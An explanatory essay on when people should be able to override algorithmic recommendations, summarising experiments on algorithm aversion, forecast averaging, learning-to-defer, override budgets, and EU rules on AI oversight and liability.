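These mistakes have to be weighed against the possibility that people would refuse to use a model they couldn't override. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 participants to predict students' results on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a model that had the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it. When they could change each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could change half the forecasts by any amount, 73% did.

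Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% of those who couldn't change the model chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by up to 10 points and 68% of those who could adjust it by up to 2. Allowing only small adjustments may therefore gain most of the extra users while limiting how much they can worsen the predictions.

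Letting people adjust the model reduces average error only if enough of them would otherwise have ignored it. Suppose people are off by 25 points on their own, by 17.5 with the model unchanged, and by 19 when they adjust it. If letting them adjust it raises the share using the model from 32% to 76%, the average error falls from 22.6 to 20.4. But if 95% would have used the unchanged model, the average error would have been about 17.9, and it would rise to 19 even if everyone used the adjustable version. An organisation that can require its staff to use the model therefore has less to gain from letting them adjust it.

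Sele and Chugunova's results fit this reasoning. Participants chose between an algorithm and another, equally accurate person, and they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust its recommendations raised that share by only 7 percentage points, and accuracy fell.

The right to override was also popular in the 2025 pricing experiment, but it reduced profits. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants chose to use the algorithm in about 82% of decisions when they could override it, compared with 53% when they couldn't. The average market price was 2.21 with override rights and 2.95 without them. Because the two firms in each market shared a fixed number of sales at the lower of their prices, their average profit was also about a quarter lower with override rights.

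The overrides did so much damage because they interrupted a strategy that took several rounds to work. The algorithm recommended a price of 4, the most that customers would pay. If a rival charged less, it recommended 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. Participants often charged more than 1 when the algorithm recommended 1, which delayed the return to 4. They also charged less than 4 in many of the rounds when it recommended 4. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a bad change to one student's forecast did not affect the next forecast.

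These overrides hurt the firms but helped their customers, who paid less. A competition regulator might therefore welcome them.

### Experts and lay people

Experts seem to rely on models less than lay people do, which helps only if they have relevant knowledge that the model doesn't capture. Logg and colleagues compared lay people with national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which hurt their accuracy. Some of the tasks, such as guessing a stranger's weight, gave them little chance to use their expertise.

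Dell'Acqua's recruiters show a similar pattern. The perfect AI raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters and by 11 among those who called themselves very experienced. With the weaker AI, the very experienced recruiters gained about 3 points and the others gained almost nothing. Experience may have helped recruiters improve on the weaker AI but kept them from making full use of the perfect one. However, the groups were small, and the differences could be due to chance.

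A much larger experiment suggests that some experts hardly react to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random for each applicant. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

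The officers paid little attention to the score, which protected applicants from the arbitrary choice of model. This doesn't show that the officers made good decisions, because they might have paid just as little attention to a useful score. The university also told them to treat the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. Experts whose screens start with a recommendation and a button to confirm it may behave differently.

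Laboratory studies of lay people are therefore a poor guide to how often experts will override a model. They may be a better guide to mistakes such as averaging, but an organisation should still check its own log before choosing a remedy.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely decides a case alone may gradually lose the ability to spot the model's mistakes. This differs from inattention, which should improve soon after the organisation removes the model. The doctors in the 2025 colonoscopy study were working without AI when their results got worse, so accepting the AI's wrong answers can't explain the decline. But the study is too weak to prove that they lost skill, so it is mainly a reason to monitor reviewers' skills.

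Short experiments can't settle the question, because skills built over years could take months to fade. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were no less accurate on the second half of the résumés than on the first, but the whole job took about an hour.

If reviewers make fewer overrides each year and a smaller share of them are right, the reviewers may be losing skill, or the model may have improved and left only mistakes that are harder to find. An organisation can't tell which from the override log alone, but it can regularly give reviewers some cases without the model, keeping them about equally difficult each time. Falling accuracy on those cases would point to a loss of skill. If accuracy recovers after a few days of working without the model, the reviewers were probably just out of practice.

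## Choosing how to combine a person with a model

An organisation whose reviewers override the wrong cases can train them or change what it asks them to do. It could average their estimates with the model's, give them only some of the cases, or let only some of their overrides take effect. The best choice depends mostly on what reviewers know that the model doesn't include, and on whether they can recognise when that knowledge matters.

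### Averaging the two estimates

Averaging suits decisions that depend on a number, such as a sales forecast. The person writes down a forecast before seeing the model's, and a fixed rule takes a weighted average of the two. To set the weights, the organisation needs three figures from past cases: σM, the standard deviation of the model's errors; σH, the standard deviation of the person's errors; and ρ, the correlation between the two sets of errors. A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a ρ near 1 means the person and the model tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases.

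If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the combined error varies least when the weight on the model is

(σH² − ρσHσM) / (σH² + σM² − 2ρσHσM)

and the person's forecast gets the remaining weight. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives this formula for combining measurements in physics. Bates and Granger proposed the same approach for forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). A manager who is usually 8 units too high can still contribute, because the company can subtract 8 first.

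Suppose the standard deviation of forecast errors is 10 for the model (σM) and 15 for the manager (σH), and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3. The weight on the model is (225 − 45)/(225 + 100 − 90), or about 0.77. If the model forecasts sales of 100 and the manager forecasts 140, the combined forecast is about 109. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 9.3, compared with 10 for the model alone, so the manager's forecast helps even though it is considerably less accurate than the model's.

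The manager's weight is positive only if ρ is below σM/σH, which is 0.67 here. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that averaging two unbiased forecasts can beat the better one only under this condition. If ρ were 0.8, the manager's weight would be about −0.24, which would move the combined forecast away from the manager's. Lista warns that in this range the calculated accuracy depends heavily on ρ, which is hard to estimate. A company that gets a negative weight would usually be safer using the model alone.

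*Forecast combinations* reports that simple averages are hard to beat, partly because estimated weights contain errors. Bates and Granger also suggested ignoring the correlation and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error. In the example, this gives the model a weight of 0.69, and the combined forecast has an error of 9.4, almost as low as possible. Equal weights give an error of 10.2, slightly worse than the model alone.

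Blattberg and Hoch base their case for equal weights on five business forecasting situations. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, they report that the combination of model and manager always beat either alone, and on average explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. But their models were simple ones from 1990, and a company with a much stronger model has less reason to give its managers half the weight.

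Averaging works best when reviewers have a general feel for the market that they can't put into words. It wastes specific knowledge, as in the earlier promotion example, where a weight of 0.23 would add only 9 of the 40 extra sales.

### Collecting what the reviewer knows

When reviewers can name what they know, the organisation can record it as a fact and use past results to estimate how much it should change the model's prediction. A company might ask its planners to tick a box whenever a customer has announced a promotion. Suppose that in 100 such cases, the model's forecasts were too low by 12 units on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 3, so the company can be confident that promotions matter and add about 12 units to the forecast whenever a planner ticks the box.

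Using reviewers' answers as inputs to the model requires facts that recur and that reviewers report consistently. It can't handle a broken leg, which happens too rarely for the model to estimate its effect. It can also fail if reviewers learn which answers produce the decision they want. A planner who likes to keep plenty of stock may start ticking the promotion box when a promotion is only a rumour, so the company needs to check a sample of the answers.

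Sometimes a reviewer knows only that an answer is unreasonable. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) considers an analyst who uses this knowledge to set limits on the algorithm's price instead of overriding it case by case. In its example, an algorithm fits a straight line to sales at a few tested prices, although real demand may not follow one.

Suppose a product costs €30, and a shop sells 70, 65, 60, 20 and 10 units at €30, €40, €50, €60 and €70. The algorithm fits a straight line to these sales and charges about €54. But the analyst can see that the shop made the most profit at €50, and knows that a rival charges €51. If sales at €54 are close to the 20 units sold at €60, the shop makes a profit of about €480, compared with €1,200 at €50. A cap of €50 prevents this mistake and still lets the algorithm choose lower prices. If the rival raised its price, the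 cap would become a mistake unless someone removed it.

### Sending each case to one of them

Routing uses either the person's judgement or the model's in each case, so the two never have to be combined. The pooled experiments gave some reason to try dividing the work, and the metals seller's simulated hybrid rule is one way to do it.

The simplest rule sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is low, but the person may be no better at the cases that the model finds hard. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 60% of blurred scans and 90% of scans with an unusual implant, while a doctor correctly diagnoses 55% and 97%. A confidence rule gives the blurred scans to the doctor and the implant scans to the model. With equal numbers of each, 72.5% of the diagnoses are right. Swapping the assignments raises this to 78.5%.

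*Learning to defer* is a method for learning from data how best to divide cases between a person and a model. Mozannar and Sontag developed an influential version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). It combines a classifier that predicts the answer with a rejector that decides whether to pass the case to a person. The best rejector passes a case to the person when, given the recorded facts, the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

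*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains how to train a system to answer and to defer to an expert at the same time. The system produces a score for each possible answer and one more for deferring. Each training case includes the right answer and the expert's answer. Training always raises the score of the right answer, but raises the deferral score only if the expert was right. In use, the system defers when the deferral score is the highest. It can therefore learn that doctors do well on scans with implants without learning what they notice in those scans.

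The method needs cases with known answers, which selective labels can make scarce. It also needs enough reviewers to handle the cases it refers to them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the method to several experts with limited time. If one doctor can read only 100 of 1,000 scans, the doctor's time is best used on the 100 where their advantage over the model is largest, even if they would do slightly better than the model on 300.

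A rule that was right last month can fail because people's performance changes, even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms and correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If a model clears 78%, it should take over during the morning, but a rule based on the radiologists' daily average can't switch between them.

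Mou and colleagues' system uses an expert's recent results to decide whether to defer to them. It beat standard deferral systems in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted. But the system only gets feedback on the expert's accuracy from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when the radiologist has recovered. Sending the radiologist a few cases at random would provide the missing results.

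*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a related problem where the available experts change and the system has to learn as it goes. In one test with blurry or otherwise degraded images, the system chose among three groups of human labellers with average accuracies of about 44%. This produced substantially more accurate answers than choosing a group at random.

Routing can also determine whether the person or the model looks at a case first. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an analysis of medical care by Dai and Singh. For low-risk patients, they favour having AI screen cases first, which avoids unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, they favour having a specialist decide first and AI give a second opinion, which reduces missed diagnoses. For some patients in between, they favour using no AI, even though these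 patients' diagnoses are the most uncertain. A hospital that automatically sought AI advice on its most uncertain cases could therefore be making those decisions worse.

### Screening overrides

An organisation can let reviewers see every case and still decide which of their overrides take effect. It predicts the value of each proposed override, accepts the promising ones, and blocks the others or sends them to a second person. Zalando, for example, screens overrides by ranking them by forecast profit margin.

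In the earlier example, 40 of 100 overrides gained €500 each and 60 lost €300 each, for a total gain of €2,000. Suppose a screen blocks 40 of the bad overrides and 10 of the good ones. The remaining 30 good overrides gain €15,000 and the 20 bad ones lose €6,000, so the total rises to €9,000. That is enough to cover the €5,000 in review costs, which the original €2,000 was not. A screen that blocked half the overrides at random would cut the original gain to €1,000 on average.

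A company can save more by predicting which recommendations are worth showing to a reviewer. In *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025) used four years of purchasing orders from a maker of materials-handling equipment to train models that predict when a planner would improve an order. Planners adjusted 3.5% of recommendations, according to Imdahl's slides about the project, so most of their checking changed nothing. With the models, the manufacturer could automate about 84% of recommendations and keep three times as many of the planners' improvements as it would by automating the same share at random.

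Random automation would keep about 16% of the improvements, while the targeted version kept roughly half. Whether losing the other half is acceptable depends on the value of those improvements and the cost of the planners' time. Suppose a review costs €5 and an improvement is worth €100. A review then pays for itself if the chance of an improvement is above 5%. If each reviewed case also provides data worth €2 for retraining, the threshold falls to 3%. Imdahl and colleagues chose their threshold by balancing costs in a similar way.

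A screen works best when it uses signs that a reviewer is likely to improve on the model's recommendation. At the car-parts retailer, for example, it could favour overrides on new products and require a second approval for overrides that a store owner had requested.

A screen may block the overrides that contain the most private information. If it tests an override against the model's own forecast, a manager who knows that a style is finished will look as wrong as one who is guessing. A second approver, unlike an automatic block, can consider the manager's evidence. The company can also let a random tenth of the rejected overrides take effect to check whether the screen is still right to reject them.

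### Limiting the number of overrides

Limiting the number of overrides makes reviewers choose which ones matter most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use K overrides over T periods. At each opportunity, the person should override only if the gain from doing so is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two days to use it. On any day, there is a 50% chance that overriding would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain €60 and a 25% chance that it would gain €300. Any gain is worth taking on the last day, so waiting until then is worth €90 on average. On the first day, the caseworker should therefore pass up a gain of €60 but take one of €300. With three days left, the threshold for using the override is €142.50, because the caseworker has more chances to find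 a good case.

The pattern of gains matters more than their size. If every gain were ten times larger, the threshold would be too, and the caseworker would override in the same cases. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of distributions. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 45% chance of gaining €20 and a 5% chance of gaining €1,620. The average is still €90, but the caseworker should now override on the first day only 5% of the time instead of 25%. Pokharel and colleagues also find in numerical examples that people should generally wait longer when a few cases matter far more than the rest.

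This theory doesn't show that an organisation should impose a limit on overrides. In the model, an override either helps or makes no difference, so a limit can only reduce the total gain. The model applies when scarcity forces rationing, for example when there are few housing places. The case for a voluntary limit depends on some overrides being harmful, a possibility the model leaves out.

Limiting the number of overrides works best when reviewers can tell which of their overrides are better. Suppose 30 of a reviewer's 100 overrides gain €200 each and the other 70 lose €60 each, for a total gain of €1,800. If the reviewer is most confident about the 30 good ones, a limit of 30 overrides raises the gain to €6,000. If the reviewer can't tell which ones are better, the same limit reduces the gain to €540 on average. The stronger bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker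 ones, so the same limit for everyone would have blocked good overrides as well as bad.

Pokharel and colleagues also examined homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm, so the researchers reconstructed their usual rule from 34 facts about each household and counted decisions that broke it as overrides. When the rule would have given a household transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send it to a shelter instead if more people had recently left transitional housing. The odds of such an override fell by 19% for a typical increase of about four people leaving in a week.

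Caseworkers also departed from the rule more often on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than on other weekdays. They may have used their discretion early in the week, or households that had waited over the weekend may have had more unusual situations. The data don't include the gain from each override, so they can't show whether caseworkers saved their discretion for the right households.

A fixed monthly limit also encourages people to use up their remaining overrides on the last day of the month. This is harmless in the theory, but in practice these extra overrides may make decisions worse. Letting unused overrides carry over would reduce this incentive, and overrides in emergencies shouldn't count towards the limit.

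### Giving more authority to reviewers with a good record

If some reviewers are reliably better than others, a company can give the better ones more freedom, but they are hard to identify. Suppose 50 reviewers each make 100 overrides, and the gain from one override has a standard deviation of €400. Each reviewer's average gain then has a standard error of €40. Even if no reviewer has any skill and the true average gain is zero, the highest of the 50 averages will be about €90 per override by luck.

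A company can correct for this by moving each reviewer's result towards the group average. It should keep a share of each reviewer's difference from the average equal to the variance of true skill divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. If true skill varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of €20 and the standard error is €40, the share is 400/(400 + 1,600), or 20%. A reviewer who appears €90 better than average is then probably about €18 better. With 1,600 overrides each, the standard error falls to €10 and the share rises to 80%.

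These figures assume that the company can calculate the gain from each override, as it can when it later learns the true demand. If it has to block half the overrides at random to estimate the gain, the standard error for 100 proposals doubles to €80, and the company should expect only about 6% of a reviewer's apparent lead to be real.

A good record can also come from easy cases. A buyer who handles mostly new car parts may outperform one who handles old ones without being more skilled, so a company should compare reviewers on similar cases. It should then test the reviewers it selects on new cases before giving them more authority, and give it only for the kinds of cases they handled well. Job titles and years of experience are a poor substitute for this test, since experience didn't predict which bail judges were better.

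### Recommending only where advice helps

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, design the model's advice around how people would respond to it, whereas the options so far take the advice as given. A recommendation to hire matters only for applicants whom the manager would otherwise reject but will hire if the model recommends it. The designer should therefore consider how good those applicants are, rather than all similar applicants.

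Suppose an algorithm has data only on applicants' personality types. Of ten applicants with one type, four are engineers. All four are good, as are two of the other six. Since most of the ten are good, an algorithm designed to be accurate would recommend hiring this type. But the manager knows which applicants are engineers and would hire them whatever the algorithm recommends, so the advice affects only the other six, four of whom are bad. If the algorithm recommends against hiring, the manager hires only the engineers and is right about eight of the ten applicants. A manager who follows the more accurate recommendation hires all ten and is right about only six.

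McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea online with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants saw which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All engineers were good, as were 60% of applicants for sales jobs and 40% of applicants for communications jobs. Used perfectly, either piece of information alone would give the right answer 76% of the time.

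| Advice | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Most accurate alone | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Silent on some types | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Designed for non-engineers, silent on some types | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |
| Designed for non-engineers | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |

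The last version did best, even though people departed from its advice in 25.6% of decisions, compared with 19.7% for the most accurate algorithm. It also beat the 76% that the person or the algorithm could have reached alone. The version in the fourth row should have done better still, because a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with it. Real participants made about five, perhaps because it was more complicated.

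The experiment was unusually favourable to this approach. Participants could see exactly how jobs and personality types related to ability, and engineers were always a safe choice. In the ten-applicant example, a manager who followed the advice not to hire would be right in only four cases. A company that used such a system and pressed its managers to follow the advice more often could do serious damage.

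Designers rarely know in advance how people will respond to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two ways to proceed. One is to record the decisions people make without advice and train the algorithm on their mistakes. This assumes that people are more willing to follow advice where they would otherwise decide badly. The other is to vary the advice at random and learn which recommendations lead to better outcomes.

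### How overrides change the model's data

Letting people change decisions also changes the data that the model later learns from, which can help. A pricing algorithm that always charges €50 has no data on sales at €40 unless a manager discounts to that price.

*Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, summarises research by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang. They find that a person and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, but only if the person's judgement is different enough to improve the algorithm's learning and not so biased that it cancels the benefit. Early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. An override that loses money in the first month may therefore still be worthwhile for what the algorithm learns from it, but this benefit shrinks as data accumulate.

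Overrides can also distort the data used to train the model. Suppose ordinary coats would sell 100 units at €50 and 140 at €40, while unfashionable ones would sell 50 at €50 and 70 at €40. Managers discount only the unfashionable coats. The records then show sales of 100 at €50 and 70 at €40, and a model with no data on fashion will estimate that discounts reduce sales, although they raise sales of both kinds by 40%. Recording the manager's reason helps, and so does blocking some discounts at random. Random blocking lets the company compare unfashionable coats at both prices, which gives the model better data and also measures whether overrides work.

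When people can override a model, some of its recommendations may rarely be tried. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) accounts for this in a system that learns rental prices by trying them. It assumes that a person accepts a recommended price with a probability that depends on the situation, and otherwise sets their own. If an owner accepts 90% of weekend recommendations but 20% of midweek ones, 100 recommendations of each kind produce 90 tests of the recommended weekend prices and only 20 of the midweek ones. The system has to learn from the price the owner charged, because recording its own recommendation instead would corrupt the data.

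Reducing human review leaves less data for the model to learn from. When Imdahl and colleagues automated most orders, they no longer learned what planners would have done with them, information the screening model needed for retraining. Their models nevertheless remained accurate over time, partly because the automation threshold accounted for the value of learning from planners' decisions. A company that automates a whole category of decisions without keeping a sample for review lacks this protection.

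### Setting up the arrangement

A company setting up a new arrangement can start with a trial in which it records the model's recommendations but doesn't show them to reviewers. It can then measure the errors of both, how closely those errors correlate, and how often one is right when the other is wrong. Averaging the two judgments won't help much if the errors are highly correlated. If the reviewers and the model do better on different, recognisable kinds of case, it will probably help to route each case to whichever handles that kind better. The trial should cover at least one normal business cycle, which may mean a year for car parts.

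The company then introduces its chosen arrangement and logs enough data to revise it. It should record the recommendation, the final decision, the reason, the model version, the reviewer's own estimate if there is one, and whether a rule or a person decided who would handle the case. It should also exempt a random sample of cases from the usual rule, sending some automated cases to reviewers and blocking some overrides.

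*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts judge a sample of AI answers by the standards they apply to their own work, then automating as much as possible while meeting those standards. The threshold for letting the model act alone is set before the results are seen. The paper also shows that the number of evaluations needed depends on how good the AI is.

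Suppose a company will release answers without review only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2% are wrong. It needs to check 149 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers will pass this test 86% of the time. A model that is wrong once in 100 also meets the standard, but will pass only 22% of the time, so the company would need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

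The company should set a review date at the start, and move that date up if it replaces the model, changes the reviewers' incentives or begins serving different customers. Any of these changes can make the old weights and thresholds wrong.

The company should also write down what would make it withdraw the override. Suppose an override has to gain €50 to cover the cost of review. If the plausible gain for one kind of case is between €5 and €35, the company should stop reviewing those cases routinely, though it can still let people intervene in an emergency. If the range is €5 to €80, the evidence is inconclusive, so the company needs to decide beforehand whether it would continue the trial or stop.

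The conditions for withdrawing the model are separate. The company might suspend it as soon as a fault appears in its input data, and withdraw it from any type of case in which reviewers alone do clearly better than the model alone or the two together. Enough reviewers must still be able to handle those cases without the model, so they need regular practice doing so from the beginning.

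## Who answers for the outcome

An organisation that has decided how to combine a person with a model still has to settle who answers for a bad decision. Legal liability, the duty to explain the decision and the blame may fall on different parties. Suppose a credit agency mixes up two people's debts and gives a loan applicant a low score, and a loan officer then refuses the loan. The agency or the bank may owe the applicant compensation. In the EU, either may also have to explain the part it played. But the applicant will probably blame the loan officer most, who may have had no way to spot the mistake.

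### Who is legally liable

In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its staff cause through negligence at work. Negligence means a lack of reasonable care, so a court considers what a careful person would have done with the same information. An override isn't negligent just because it turns out badly, and following a recommendation isn't automatically a defence.

The company that made the model can be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective model can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the model was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely.

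The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured patient by arguing that a doctor should have overridden the model. It can only try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards, under national law.

The directive covers injuries and some private losses, but not a company's lost profits. A retailer that loses money on a recommended price therefore has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on general rules against misleading claims. The European Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI but dropped it in 2025.

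### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets out what organisations must do before anything goes wrong. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in lending, hiring, courts and public services, but not those that set clothing prices. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify targeted job advertising as high-risk, and that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself remove a system from that category.

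The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

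Neither article requires evidence that overrides improve decisions. Organisations must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs may not include the reviewer's reasons. Six months may also be too short to judge the results, as it would have been for the car-parts retailer.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

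### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

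Article 22 can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision, but a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court was concerned that applicants would otherwise have no recourse, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

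The ruling makes adherence legally relevant, but the Court didn't set a percentage. High adherence alone doesn't prove that reviewers depend on a score, because they might have reached the same decisions without it, as the Wisconsin judge often did. A bank would have better evidence that its loan officers decide for themselves if it recorded their views before they saw the score. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text.

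### Who must explain the decision

The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain a decision that significantly affects them. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't use this right before then.

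A model's role in a single case is hard to explain because nobody knows what the reviewer would have decided without it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court faced this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison had referred to his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Loomis argued that he couldn't properly challenge the score because its developer kept the formula secret.

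The court upheld the sentence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The ruling allows judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must receive a written warning about the tool's limits, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. The judge is therefore answerable for the sentence, whatever the score contributed. But a judge can usually find other factors to cite, so the explanation doesn't show whether the score made the sentence longer.

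Some banks use their own models to rate borrowers when calculating how much capital they need. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating, and to record each override and who was responsible for it. They must also analyse how the loans with overridden ratings perform, both overall and for each person responsible. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American regulators treated frequent or consistently successful overrides as a sign that the model may need revising.

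These rules require records close to the log that a company needs to judge its overrides, but the bank still can't know how the loans it refused would have turned out.

### How jurors judge doctors

Some legal scholars warned that doctors who accepted unusual advice from AI would be more exposed to malpractice claims, because the law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults acting as jurors.

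Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans, members of the German public and 248 German doctors. German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint themselves, so doctors' opinions matter more there than jurors'.

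| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice, but that doctor had also departed from standard care. When doctors in the 2020 experiment gave the same dose, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. By 2023, the effect of following the AI had fallen to 0.42 points among Americans. Attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

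Rejecting the AI's advice gave doctors no clear protection when it recommended the unusual dose. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor who rejected this advice slightly lower than the one who followed it. In the later experiment, the two ratings were close enough in every group to meet the researchers' preset standard for equivalence.

Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could change the result. Jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and an American judge may dismiss a claim before trial if the doctor clearly followed standard care. The experiments also consider only patients who came to harm, so they don't measure a doctor's overall risk of losing a lawsuit. Suppose following a recommendation would harm 10% of patients, and 30% of those harmed would win a lawsuit. Rejecting it would harm 4%, and 50% of those harmed would win. Rejecting the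 recommendation would then lower the doctor's overall risk of losing a lawsuit from 3% to 2%, even though jurors would side with harmed patients more often.

Radiologists face a similar problem when they dismiss a warning that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

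Some extra blame is reasonable, because this radiologist had a warning that the others didn't. But if 19 of every 20 warnings are false alarms, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them. Jurors see only the warning that was right, because dismissing a false alarm doesn't lead to a lawsuit. Information about error rates can make jurors more lenient. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

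Jurors also consider how the radiologist worked. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes another mock-jury experiment about a missed brain bleed that AI had flagged. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who read it twice. The second reading didn't help the patient in this scenario, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for taking more care. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk with a procedure that doesn't improve diagnosis, so it should measure the effect on accuracy separately.

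### Blame without control

Sometimes the person who gets the blame had little chance of preventing the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

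One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misread the situation and later received much of the blame. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised.

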